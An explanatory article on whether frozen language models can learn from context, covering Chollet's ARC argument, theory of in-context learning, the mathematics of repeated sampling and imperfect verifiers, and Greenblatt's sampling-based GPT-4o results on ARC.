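# Repeated sampling and the claim that frozen language models cannot learn

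## The dispute over frozen language models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that engineers set by training the network on an enormous amount of text. A model is frozen if its weights do not change while people use it. Models are normally frozen once training ends, so two people who open the same chatbot get answers computed from the same weights.

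In June 2024 François Chollet, a researcher at Google, argued that frozen models cannot reason about new problems. He said they only retrieve solution patterns stored during training and apply them to the case at hand. His main evidence was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy but that the language models of the time mostly failed. Ryan Greenblatt, who usually writes about AI safety, responded the same month with *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. In his experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 programs per puzzle, and the programs selected by a simple check solved half the puzzles.

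*PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer from ARC puzzles, describes the original 2019 set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems now solve almost all of it. High scores are limited evidence in the dispute, because a model can reach them either by working out each puzzle's rule or by making thousands of guesses that are then checked reliably.

### How a frozen model runs

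Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software picks one, and the chosen token joins the end of the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text. The context is everything in front of the model at a given moment: the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

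$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The same weights produce every factor in this product. What differs from one factor to the next is the context.

The network's internal memory also changes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, separate the parts of a transformer that training fixes from the parts that vary as it runs. At each step the network represents the latest token as a list of numbers, $x_t$, and multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query $W^Q x_t$, a key $W^K x_t$ and a value $W^V x_t$. It adds the key and value to a memory that holds those of all earlier tokens. It then scores the query against every stored key and outputs an average of the stored values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. A real model stacks many such layers.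 The matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are frozen, while the memory grows by one entry with every token. If a prompt contains three worked examples, their keys and values stay in the memory and can affect every later computation, but the next user starts with an empty memory and the same weights.

Two answers to one prompt can differ because the software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), a study of learning from worked examples in a prompt, represents the answer as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the examples and the question. If a model is about to describe the rule of a puzzle, and the word "fill" has probability 0.6 and "mirror" 0.3, about six runs in ten will start with "fill". The chosen word then becomes part of the context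 and changes the probabilities of all the words after it, so two runs that differ in one early word can produce quite different programs. Most systems have a temperature setting that controls how varied the draws are.

A sample is one complete answer drawn in this way. Repeated sampling with selection means drawing many samples for one problem and using a rule or check to choose which to submit. A verifier is whatever judges the samples, such as a set of unit tests for a program, a proof checker, a few worked examples or another model.

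### What an ARC puzzle looks like

Chollet designed ARC to resist memorisation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a corpus of 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, each with its own rule. A puzzle has a few example pairs, 3.3 on average, and usually one test input. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that the rule produces from it. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten symbols, which people normally see as colours. The solver has to build the whole output grid for the test input, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The original rules allowed three attempts per test input, while the competition reported in *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) allowed two.

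Solving the puzzles requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, the notions of object, number, contact and simple geometry that children have by about the age of four. It requires no language or knowledge of facts about the world.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a small example puzzle with two-by-two grids, where 0 is the background and other numbers are colours. In the first example, the input has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the output is all 1s. In the second, a 4 in the bottom left corner becomes all 4s, and in the third, a 6 in the same corner becomes all 6s. The test input has an 8 in the bottom right corner. The rule is to spread the colour of the one coloured cell over the whole grid, so the answer is all 8s.

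No example output contains an 8, so copying an old answer fails. A solver could also write the rule as a short program and check whether it reproduces the example outputs. This is called program search, and the check is useful but imperfect. A program that fills the grid with the largest number in the *left column* reproduces all three examples, because the coloured cell happens to be in that column each time. In the test input, that column contains only zeros, so the program returns an empty grid.

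### Chollet's argument in June 2024

The argument starts from a distinction that Chollet drew in 2019 between skill and intelligence. Skill is how well a system does at a task, and intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Among people the two go together, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it. A machine can have skill without intelligence, because developers can give it as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Its score is then little evidence of how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

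In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel spent most of an hour and a half pressing Chollet to apply this to language models. Chollet answered that a language model is an "interpolative memory", a very large curve fitted to its training data, which holds a bank of small solution programs. When given a familiar kind of problem, the model retrieves the right program and puts in the new values. He was willing to call that reasoning, but he reserved the more valuable sense of the word for writing a new program on the spot, from pieces of old ones, when no stored program fits.

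A thread by Chollet, reposted as *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, illustrates the difference with the equation $ax+b=c$. Most people solve it with a procedure they memorised at school. Someone who knew only the four arithmetic operations and had never seen such an equation would have to invent the procedure. Chollet held that language models cannot do this on their own but can be part of a program search that does.

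Chollet's evidence came from ARC, and he argued by elimination. Each puzzle has a simple solution that would take only a few lines of Python. Language models have the core knowledge. Chollet also thought they could take in the grids, because a model given further training on some of the puzzles easily handles small variations of them. Yet with plain prompting, GPT-4o solved only 9% of the public evaluation puzzles and 5% of a set kept off the internet, according to Chollet and colleagues. Chollet concluded that the models failed because the puzzles were unfamiliar. The weak step is the claim that models can take in the grids. Success after training on ARC does not show that a model without such training reads the grids correctly. Patel raised this doubt when he pointed out that the models were getting the puzzles as long strings of digits.

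Chollet made the remark about freezing when Patel mentioned Jack Cole, whose much smaller model had reached about 35%. Cole's system retrained itself briefly on the examples in each test puzzle, and Chollet said that without this step it would score 1 or 2%. Language models are ordinarily used without such a step. "The model is frozen," he said, adding that it learns nothing on the fly and that its state does not adapt to the task.

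Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. A score of 80% on ARC would not be enough by itself, he said, because a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them until some overlapped with the test. But if a model reached 80% without training that tried to anticipate the test set, he said, language models were "quite possibly" on the way to general intelligence. Six months later, in a statement that Willison (2024) copied to his blog, Chollet credited OpenAI's o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

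### Patel's objections and what Chollet granted

Patel's most effective objection was that people also learn by drilling. Children practise arithmetic, then algebra, then calculus for years, and do not become mathematicians just by being shown the axioms of set theory. We say that these children have learned algebra, not memorised it, and Patel asked why a model that can solve any problem of the same kind should be described differently. Chollet accepted much of this. He said that what people learn in school is mostly memorisation, that adding numbers means running a stored program, and that people need a stock of old programs to build new ones. But he replied that people have a memory without being limited to it.

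A related objection was that memory and reasoning lie on one spectrum, and that larger models are moving along it. A network with a limited number of weights cannot store every case separately, so training pushes it towards compact programs that cover many cases, and perhaps eventually towards programs for learning new skills. Chollet agreed with most of this. He said that human thought always mixes pattern matching and reasoning, that compression produces generalisation, and that language models clearly generalise to some extent. When Patel suggested that models already cover the earliest part of the spectrum, Chollet answered "I think so." When Patel proposed that the middle layers of a transformer might be combining stored pieces into new programs, Chollet answered "Possibly. Why not?", and asked why, in that case, the models failed at ARC.

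He still argued that a fitted curve can generalise only locally, to new points close to many old ones. Generalising further, he said, requires a search through discrete programs, which can find a general rule from one or two examples but has far too many combinations to try. He preferred to combine the two, using a neural network to suggest where to search. He also ruled that letting a language model write and run code on ARC was legitimate, which brings him closer to Greenblatt's method than the tone of the later argument suggests.

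These concessions make it hard to read Chollet as saying that language models only look up answers. He and Patel disagree about how far the models can go beyond what they have stored, and Patel himself identified the crux as how much generalisation is happening inside them. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a summary by a writer who sides mostly with Chollet, makes the fair point that Patel was judging intelligence by its outputs and Chollet by the process behind them, a difference that no benchmark score alone could have settled.

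### Two claims that come apart

Two claims run together in this debate.

- **Claim A:** drawing many samples and selecting among them accounts for the scores that language models get on reasoning problems.
- **Claim B:** a model with fixed weights cannot learn while it is in use.

Chollet asserted B in the interview. Neither A nor B implies the other, but someone who believes B would naturally say A about Greenblatt's result, because A credits the search and treats the model as a source of guesses.

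Suppose a model uses the examples in its prompt, but badly. Without them it writes a correct program once in a million samples, and with them once in a thousand. A single sample is still nearly always wrong, so almost the whole score comes from drawing thousands of samples and checking them, which is consistent with A. But the thousandfold improvement came from the context, with no change of weights, which is evidence against B. The opposite could be true of a benchmark of school arithmetic problems on which, Patel noted, models scored 95%. Chollet called it a memorisation benchmark. If he was right, and a model finds the proper template at the first try, then the result is compatible with B, but A is false because selection has contributed nothing.

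Both claims could also be true. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, is a close example, though it did not use a language model. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force program search. Neither claim would be true of a model that reliably worked out an unfamiliar rule and gave the right answer in one sample.

The two claims therefore need different experiments. Varying the number of samples while holding the prompt fixed tests A. Varying what the prompt teaches while holding the number of samples fixed tests B. Greenblatt's argument depends on separating the two claims. He denied that choosing among a few thousand programs counts as learning, and concluded that some learning must have happened earlier, when the model read the examples and wrote programs close enough to the right one for so small a search to succeed. However, a model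 can also write several attempts within a single answer and drop the bad ones, and counting samples will miss that selection.

### Three things people mean by "learning"

Claim B is also ambiguous, because "learning" has at least three meanings in this dispute.

| Term | What happens |
|---|---|
| Weight change | Training alters the weights, and the alteration lasts |
| Adaptation | The model's state changes in a way that improves its performance on the present task |
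| Rule acquisition | The model comes to apply a rule that was absent from its training data |

If learning means weight change, B is true by definition and of little interest. The sympathetic summary of the interview uses the word this way when it concludes from the locked weights that language models in some fundamental sense never learn after training. Chollet's remark about freezing relies on the same meaning, but his theory does not. *PotARCin* explains that the skill acquisition ARC measures is inferring a rule from the examples within one puzzle, which has nothing to do with long-term training. A person who solves a puzzle passes even if they forget it a minute later. By that standard, it should not matter where a model keeps the rule it has just inferred.

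Fixed weights do not rule out such an inference either. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) work through a simplified transformer whose hand-picked weights make it carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on examples in its context. For example, the hidden rule might be "multiply by some number", with 0 as the network's starting guess for that number and two examples in the context, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. One step with a step size of 0.2 moves the guess to $0.2\times(1\times3+2\times6)=3$, so for a new input of 4 the network returns 12. If the examples are instead 1 → 5 and 2 → 10, the same weights yield a guess of 5 and an answer of 20. This proves only that a frozen network *can* contain a learning procedure. Experiments are still needed to establish whether training puts one into a large language model and how general it is.

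Dherin and colleagues also prove something broader. For a transformer block with weights $W$, a context $C$ and a current token $x$, one can delete the context, add a suitable correction $\Delta W$ to the weights, and get exactly the same output:

$$T_W(C,x)=T_{W+\Delta W}(x)$$

The computer never makes this correction, but making it would be a different calculation with the same result. So it makes little sense to insist that a change in the weights could count as learning while a change in the context never could. But the theorem does not refute Chollet, because it holds for any prompt and even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing useful. It also does not show whether the correction is a good one.

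Greenblatt's case is about adaptation. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he claims that models do "at least some useful learning" from the context, though he acknowledges that it is much weaker than a person's. Patel argued from rule acquisition instead, citing a model that translated a rare language from a grammar book in its prompt. Chollet's reply also addressed rule acquisition, supposing that the training data already contained the template.

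The dispute is about in-context learning, but the term's definition does not resolve it. In-context learning means getting better at a task because of examples or information in the context, with no change to the weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues, who meant a model using knowledge from training to infer and perform a new task from its context. Chollet could fully accept that definition, since picking the right stored program from three examples would satisfy it. Dherin and colleagues use the term for something stronger, picking up patterns that need not have occurred in training.

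Only rule acquisition would seriously challenge Chollet's view, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. He accepts that new programs are made of old parts, so the combination has to be new. A model that solves the puzzle with the 8s has adapted to its examples, but a rule like "find the odd cell and fill the grid" may well occur in its training data, which outsiders cannot inspect for most large models.

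## What selecting among many samples can add, mathematically

Claim A, that sampling and selection account for a model's score, can be partly tested with arithmetic. The chance that one sample is correct and the number of samples together limit how often any selection method can succeed. These limits hold for any source of guesses, so they apply to a language model regardless of how it works internally.

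### Many samples for one problem

Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample solves a particular problem. This is the model's pass@1 on that problem. A sample fails with probability $1-p$, and if the samples are independent, $k$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Coverage is the share of problems in a benchmark for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct, and it is the average of pass@k over those problems. Coverage equals the score only if some check can pick out a correct sample.

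| Chance per sample, $p$ | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.997% | practically 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The chance that at least one sample succeeds depends on how $k$ compares with $1/p$. When $p$ is small, that chance is about 63% at $k=1/p$ and about 95% at three times as many samples. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 adds almost nothing for a problem with $p=0.1$, which 100 samples almost always solve, but it raises the chance from about 1% to 63% for a problem with $p=0.0001$. If $p$ is exactly 0, no number of samples helps, but no experiment can distinguish 0 from a very small number. Even if 10,000 samples all fail, $p$ could still be 0.0003, because a problem with that $p$ would fail every time in about one of twenty such runs.

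The formula requires independent samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a study of how to measure code-writing agents, points out that this condition holds when every sample is drawn separately from the model for the same prompt. If a system shows the model its failed attempts and asks for another, the context changes, and $p$ may change too.

Researchers do not know $p$ and have to estimate it. The obvious method is to draw $N$ samples, count the $C$ correct ones and put $C/N$ into the formula. On average the result is too low, because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so random errors in the estimate of $p$ push the average estimated failure rate up. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator without this bias. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the $N$ samples, and $\binom{N-C}{k}$ of them contain no correct sample,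 so

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

If one of ten samples is correct, the estimated pass@5 is 50%, because half of all sets of five drawn from the ten include the correct sample. Substituting the observed 10% success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 41%.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on public code, using 200 samples per problem. The probability that a single sample was correct was 0.9 for a function that adds one to every number in a list and 0.005 for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters. At a probability of 0.005, 100 samples would contain at least one correct function about 39% of the time. These probabilities also depend on the temperature setting. For a smaller version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, because a large batch benefits from variety and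 needs only one success.

### From one problem to a whole benchmark

Putting a model's average success rate into the formula gives badly wrong predictions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, had an average success rate of 27% per sample on 128 problems from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would include at least one correct answer for 96% of the problems. The measured rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

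The same unevenness explains a puzzle about larger numbers of samples. On any one problem, each further sample multiplies the chance of total failure by the same factor, $1-p$, so failure falls exponentially. With $p=0.5$, ten samples reduce it to about one in a thousand and twenty to about one in a million. Benchmark averages improve far more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined 10,000 samples per problem from the Pythia models, a family of fairly small language models, on 128 MATH problems. Failure fell exponentially on each problem, as the formula requires, but the average followed a power law:

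$$-\ln(\text{coverage at }k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When coverage is high, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. The exponent $b$ ranged from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest. Halving the left side takes about 6.5 times as many samples with the larger exponent and about 36 times as many with the smaller.

A simple case shows how exponentials can add up to a power law. Suppose that a benchmark's problems have values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of total failure is then

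$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Nine samples leave 10% of problems unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the unsolved share now takes about ten times as many samples, even though the chance of failing any given problem still falls exponentially with the number of samples. This is because the easy problems are solved early, and the remaining failures come from problems that the model rarely gets right.

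Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this is the general explanation. Let $f(p)$ be the density of problems with single-sample success rate $p$. If $f(p)$ behaves like $C\,p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, then for large $k$

$$-\ln(\text{coverage at }k)\approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is just a constant once $b$ is fixed. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average can only come from a distribution of this shape. The intuition is that after $k$ samples, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$. Their share of the benchmark is

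$$\int_0^{1/k}C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp=\frac{C}{b}\,k^{-b}$$

which is the same power law up to a constant. The even spread corresponds to $b=1$. All the Pythia exponents are below 1, so in the fitted law the density rises without limit towards $p=0$. In other words, a great many problems have a tiny $p$.

The samples are independent, so the thousandth is no more likely to be correct than the first, and a smoothly rising coverage curve does not show a model getting better with practice. The curve reflects how many of the benchmark's problems are at each level of difficulty for that model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the regularity comes partly from benchmark designers, who aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly from researchers' tendency to notice and report neat curves. Extrapolating such a curve to 100% would be rash, since some unsolved problems may have a $p$ of exactly 0.

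### How far selection can shift a model's answers

A selection rule can only choose an answer that appears among the samples. If a single sample produces a given answer with probability $\pi$, the chance that it appears among $N$ samples is at most $N\pi$. So no selection rule can make an answer more than $N$ times as likely as it was. The same limit applies to all correct answers combined. With 8,000 samples, the number Greenblatt drew per puzzle, selection can raise the probability by a factor of at most 8,000, or about 13 bits, where one bit is a doubling.

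The average boost is slightly smaller. Best-of-$N$ means scoring $N$ samples and submitting the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how far this moves the output distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the answers submitted, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. To calculate it, rank all possible samples by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single sample is equally likely to have any rank $u$, while the best of $N$ has rank $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence between the two is

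$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For $N=8{,}000$ this comes to 7.99 nats, or 11.5 bits.

Many papers used this formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-$N$ can at most raise the better answer's probability from one half to one, a change of one bit, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when a model spreads its probability over so many answers that it hardly ever repeats one, which is roughly true of long programs.

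Blind search would need far more than 11.5 or 13 bits. Suppose, very generously, that a 30-line program involves only one real decision per line, with ten options each. There are $10^{30}$ such programs. Suppose also that a trillion of them are correct, since different programs can do the same job. Then one in every $10^{18}$ is correct, and finding one takes about 60 bits. The chance that 8,000 blind guesses would include a correct program is less than one in a hundred trillion.

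For 8,000 samples to include a correct program half the time, $p$ must be about 1 in 11,500. The model has to put that share of its probability on correct programs before any selection takes place, compared with 1 in $10^{18}$ for blind search. On these made-up but lenient numbers, the model supplies about 46 of the 60 bits.

This changes how one should read Claim A. Going from one sample to 8,000 can raise the score on a puzzle from practically zero to 50%, so selection accounts for nearly all of the score when measured in points, but for the smaller share of the information when measured in bits. Both descriptions are correct, and people who argue about whether a result was "just search" are often using different ones.

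Blind search over lines of code is a weak baseline. The brute-force program that won the first ARC competition did far better because it searched over combinations of operations that a person had chosen with such puzzles in mind. With 100 well-chosen operations, there are only $10^8$ four-step programs, about 27 bits, and a computer can try them all. The designer supplied the rest of the information needed to find a solution by choosing the operations. A language model writing ordinary Python also needs that information from somewhere, and the possible sources are its training and its prompt.

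### When wrong answers pass the check

The calculations so far assume a perfect check. Let $q$ be the chance that a sample is wrong but passes anyway, and suppose that the check accepts every correct sample and the system submits the first one that passes. Each sample is then correct with probability $p$, wrong but accepted with probability $q$, and rejected with probability $1-p-q$. Adding up the chances that the first accepted sample comes at try 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $N$, and is correct, gives

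$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right]$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket tends to 1 and accuracy tends to $p/(p+q)$. If $p=0.001$ and $q=0.004$, then 10,000 samples will almost certainly include a correct answer, but the system will submit a correct answer only 20% of the time. More samples cannot help, because the proportion of correct to wrong answers that pass the check stays the same. Iyengar proves a more general version in which the check also rejects some correct samples. Rejecting correct samples matters much less than accepting wrong ones, because if no wrong answer ever passes, the rejections only make the search longer.

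Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Both come with a few tests per problem, and other researchers had written many more. Stroebl and colleagues checked programs with the original tests, then used the extra tests to determine which programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from most models on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. In one typical failure, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers, and the original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

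Models that were less accurate on single samples had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For several weak models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked sample from GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling with those tests could make these models as accurate as one GPT-4o attempt. Most of the effect came from poor tests on a subset of the problems.

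Iyengar's analysis of the same HumanEval data is consistent with this, though it seems to show the opposite. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar measured the wrong programs that passed as a share of all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues measured them as a share of all passing programs. Strong models write fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of them are close enough to correct to pass. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. With those pass rates, the strong model has $q=0.031$ and a ceiling of 97%, and the weak one has $q=0.0135$ and a ceiling of 88%.

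Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many samples to draw if submitting a wrong program does harm. When the penalty for a wrong submission was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. This is again because problems differ in difficulty. In a simplified version with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, with a chance $p=0.87$ that a sampled program is correct, and the rest are hard, with $p=0.13$. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. The first program to pass is then correct 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% of the time on a hard one. After three rejections, the chance that the problem is easy is below half a percent, so a program that passes on the fourth try is probably wrong. How far this applies elsewhere depends on the tests and on the penalty for errors,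 which the study varied but did not measure in real use.

Instead of submitting the first sample that passes, a system can do better by collecting many and submitting the most common answer. This works even when $q$ is larger than $p$, provided that the wrong answers differ from one another. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra samples make the vote more likely to choose it. Iyengar reports that on MATH, plain majority voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stalled near 43% while coverage reached 98%. Adding judges can fail in a similar way when their errors overlap. In one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges, and nine verdicts per answer worked no better than one. On a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the extra verdicts improved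 results by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so $q=0$ and every correct sample counts. Benchmarks that compare only the final number accept solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty steps, so even the measured $p$ can overstate how often a model reasons correctly. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a report from Microsoft, studies such solutions.

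In ARC the check is a handful of examples, and $q$ is not zero. The check cannot distinguish the left-column program for the puzzle with the 8s from the correct program. The correct one can be more common among the programs that pass only if the distribution that produced them makes it more likely. So a model that solves ARC puzzles by sampling must not only find programs that fit the examples, but also be more likely to produce those that carry over to a new grid.

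### Memory and learning can produce the same curve

None of this shows how a model's distribution came to be close to the answer. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, starts from an imaginary model that only recalls memorised answers. It has memorised every answer but recalls them unreliably, and some are harder to recall than others. With a suitable spread of difficulty, its coverage follows the same kind of power law, and the formula fits the measured curves of several language models on mathematics and coding. Levi also trained a small image generator to reproduce pictures from its training data, counting an attempt as a success when the copy was close enough. Coverage rose with the number of attempts much as the formula predicted.

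The fit does not show that language models work by memory, because Levi had to add a factor for the highest coverage a real model can reach, and a version in which repeated attempts become increasingly similar fits about as well. But if a system that only retrieves can produce the curve, the curve is not evidence against Chollet. It is not evidence for him either, since Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem depends only on how many problems have a small $p$, whatever the reason.

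One can see what is missing by splitting up the 60 bits. Write $p_{\text{blind}}$ for the chance that a blind guess is correct, $p_0$ for the chance that the model writes a correct program without seeing the puzzle's examples, and $p_C$ for the chance when the examples are in its context. Then

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{blind}}}=\log_2\frac{p_0}{p_{\text{blind}}}+\log_2\frac{p_C}{p_0}+\log_2\frac{1}{p_C}$$

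The terms on the right are the bits contributed by training, the bits contributed by the examples, and the bits left for selection. For the model imagined earlier, which succeeds once in a million samples without the examples and once in a thousand with them, training accounts for 40 bits, the examples for 10 and selection for 10. Drawing more samples from one fixed prompt measures only $p_C$, so it cannot separate the contribution of training from that of the examples.

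Picking the right program out of a thousand equally likely stored ones gains about 10 bits of information. Even a clean measurement showing that the examples supply 10 bits would therefore not refute Chollet's claim.

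## Sampling thousands of programs per ARC puzzle

GPT-4o solved half of a set of ARC puzzles by generating about 8,000 programs for each. Greenblatt also reported scores for fewer samples, weaker prompts and a version without revisions, and other researchers have run similar procedures with other models. Comparing these results gives a rough estimate of how much the sampling contributed.

### AlphaCode

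Greenblatt called his method similar in spirit to AlphaCode, a system Google's DeepMind built for programming contests. A contest problem comes with a written description and a few example tests, and the judges run each submission on further hidden tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) sampled up to a million programs per problem from models trained on public code and past contest solutions. The system discarded the roughly 99% of programs that failed the example tests. On about one problem in ten, no program passed.

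On other problems thousands of programs remained, and many of them did the same thing with different code. A second model wrote extra test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten. This order worked best, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways.

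The best version of AlphaCode solved 21% of one set of problems with 1,000 samples per problem, 26% with 10,000, 32% with 100,000 and 34% with a million. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. All the training data predated the test problems, and Li and colleagues found that AlphaCode did not copy sections of code from the training data.

### Greenblatt's procedure

AlphaCode's engineers had trained it for contests. Greenblatt did not retrain GPT-4o, and put the preparation into the prompt instead.

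GPT-4o received every grid both as an image and as text. The text mattered because the model read images of grids badly. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* reports that the model could not extract cell colours from grids larger than 12 by 12 and was poor at it even at 8 by 8. For puzzles in which the grid keeps its size, the text gave each cell a spreadsheet coordinate such as A7 and grouped touching cells of one colour into shapes. It then listed each shape again as if the shape sat in the top left corner, so that copies of a shape in different places looked the same. The best version of the prompt also listed which cells changed colour between input and output.

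The prompt then gave GPT-4o several worked examples, written by hand, in which the solver reasons about what the rule might be, then about how to code it, and finally writes a Python program. Greenblatt wrote one set of examples for puzzles in which the grid changes size and another for the rest. A full prompt was about 30,000 tokens long. He sampled 5,120 programs per puzzle, using four versions of the prompt.

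Software then ran each program on the puzzle's examples and counted the wrong cells in its output. Greenblatt took 12 of the programs that came closest without being right, showed GPT-4o each one's output next to the correct output, and asked for a corrected version. He drew 3,040 revisions per puzzle, with more for the closest programs, and skipped the revisions if at least 32 programs had already passed.

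Each program that reproduced all the examples then ran on the test input, and the three most common output grids became the three submissions. If these programs gave fewer than three different grids, outputs from programs that came close to reproducing the examples filled the remaining places. The software also rejected any output identical to the test input, because no ARC rule leaves the test grid unchanged and a program that does nothing can look close to correct.

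The project took six days and cost about $40,000 in OpenAI fees. The method solved 50% of 100 public evaluation puzzles and 72% of 100 puzzles from the easier training set, where people recruited online average 85%. Greenblatt had tuned the method on other puzzles, including a separate 100 from the evaluation set. With samples of 100, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Allowing two submissions instead of three lowered the scores to 48% and 70%.

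### How much of the score came from sampling

The partial versions of the method, all scored on the evaluation puzzles, give these results:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts and revisions | 8,160 | 50% |

With the best prompt, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each doubling of the number of samples, from 8 samples upward. It was 30% at 1,024 samples, which implies about 9% at 8. The method scored 37% without revisions, so around 28 of those points came from drawing thousands of programs instead of 8.

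Better prompts made additional GPT-4o samples more useful, as a larger model did for AlphaCode. The difference between 25% and 30% is only five puzzles, but the effect is larger when measured in samples. Greenblatt estimated that the first prompt would have needed about 43,000 samples to reach 37%. That is a gain of 12 points over 5.4 doublings, or 2.2 points per doubling instead of 3.

Revision gave the largest gain for the compute it used. It raised the score by 13 points, whereas the trend suggests that 3,040 more ordinary samples in place of the 3,040 revisions would have raised it by 2. Revision also fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures on the training puzzles, so the gain was probably not luck. Greenblatt calculated that without revision, the best prompt would have needed about 100,000 samples to reach 50%, and the first prompt 1.5 million. He extrapolated these figures from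 a line fitted to a few thousand samples, and he expected the fit to fail within ten more doublings of the number of samples.

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, ran a closely related procedure on all 400 public evaluation puzzles with five open-weight models. They compared 6,000 independent samples with 3,000 samples followed by 3,000 revisions, and allowed two submissions.

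| Model | One program | 6,000 samples | 3,000 samples, 3,000 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 1.00% | 5.63% | 14.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | 1.00% | 12.63% | 19.87% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 1.50% | 12.88% | 25.25% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.75% | 18.50% | 25.62% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.50% | 19.75% | 26.25% |

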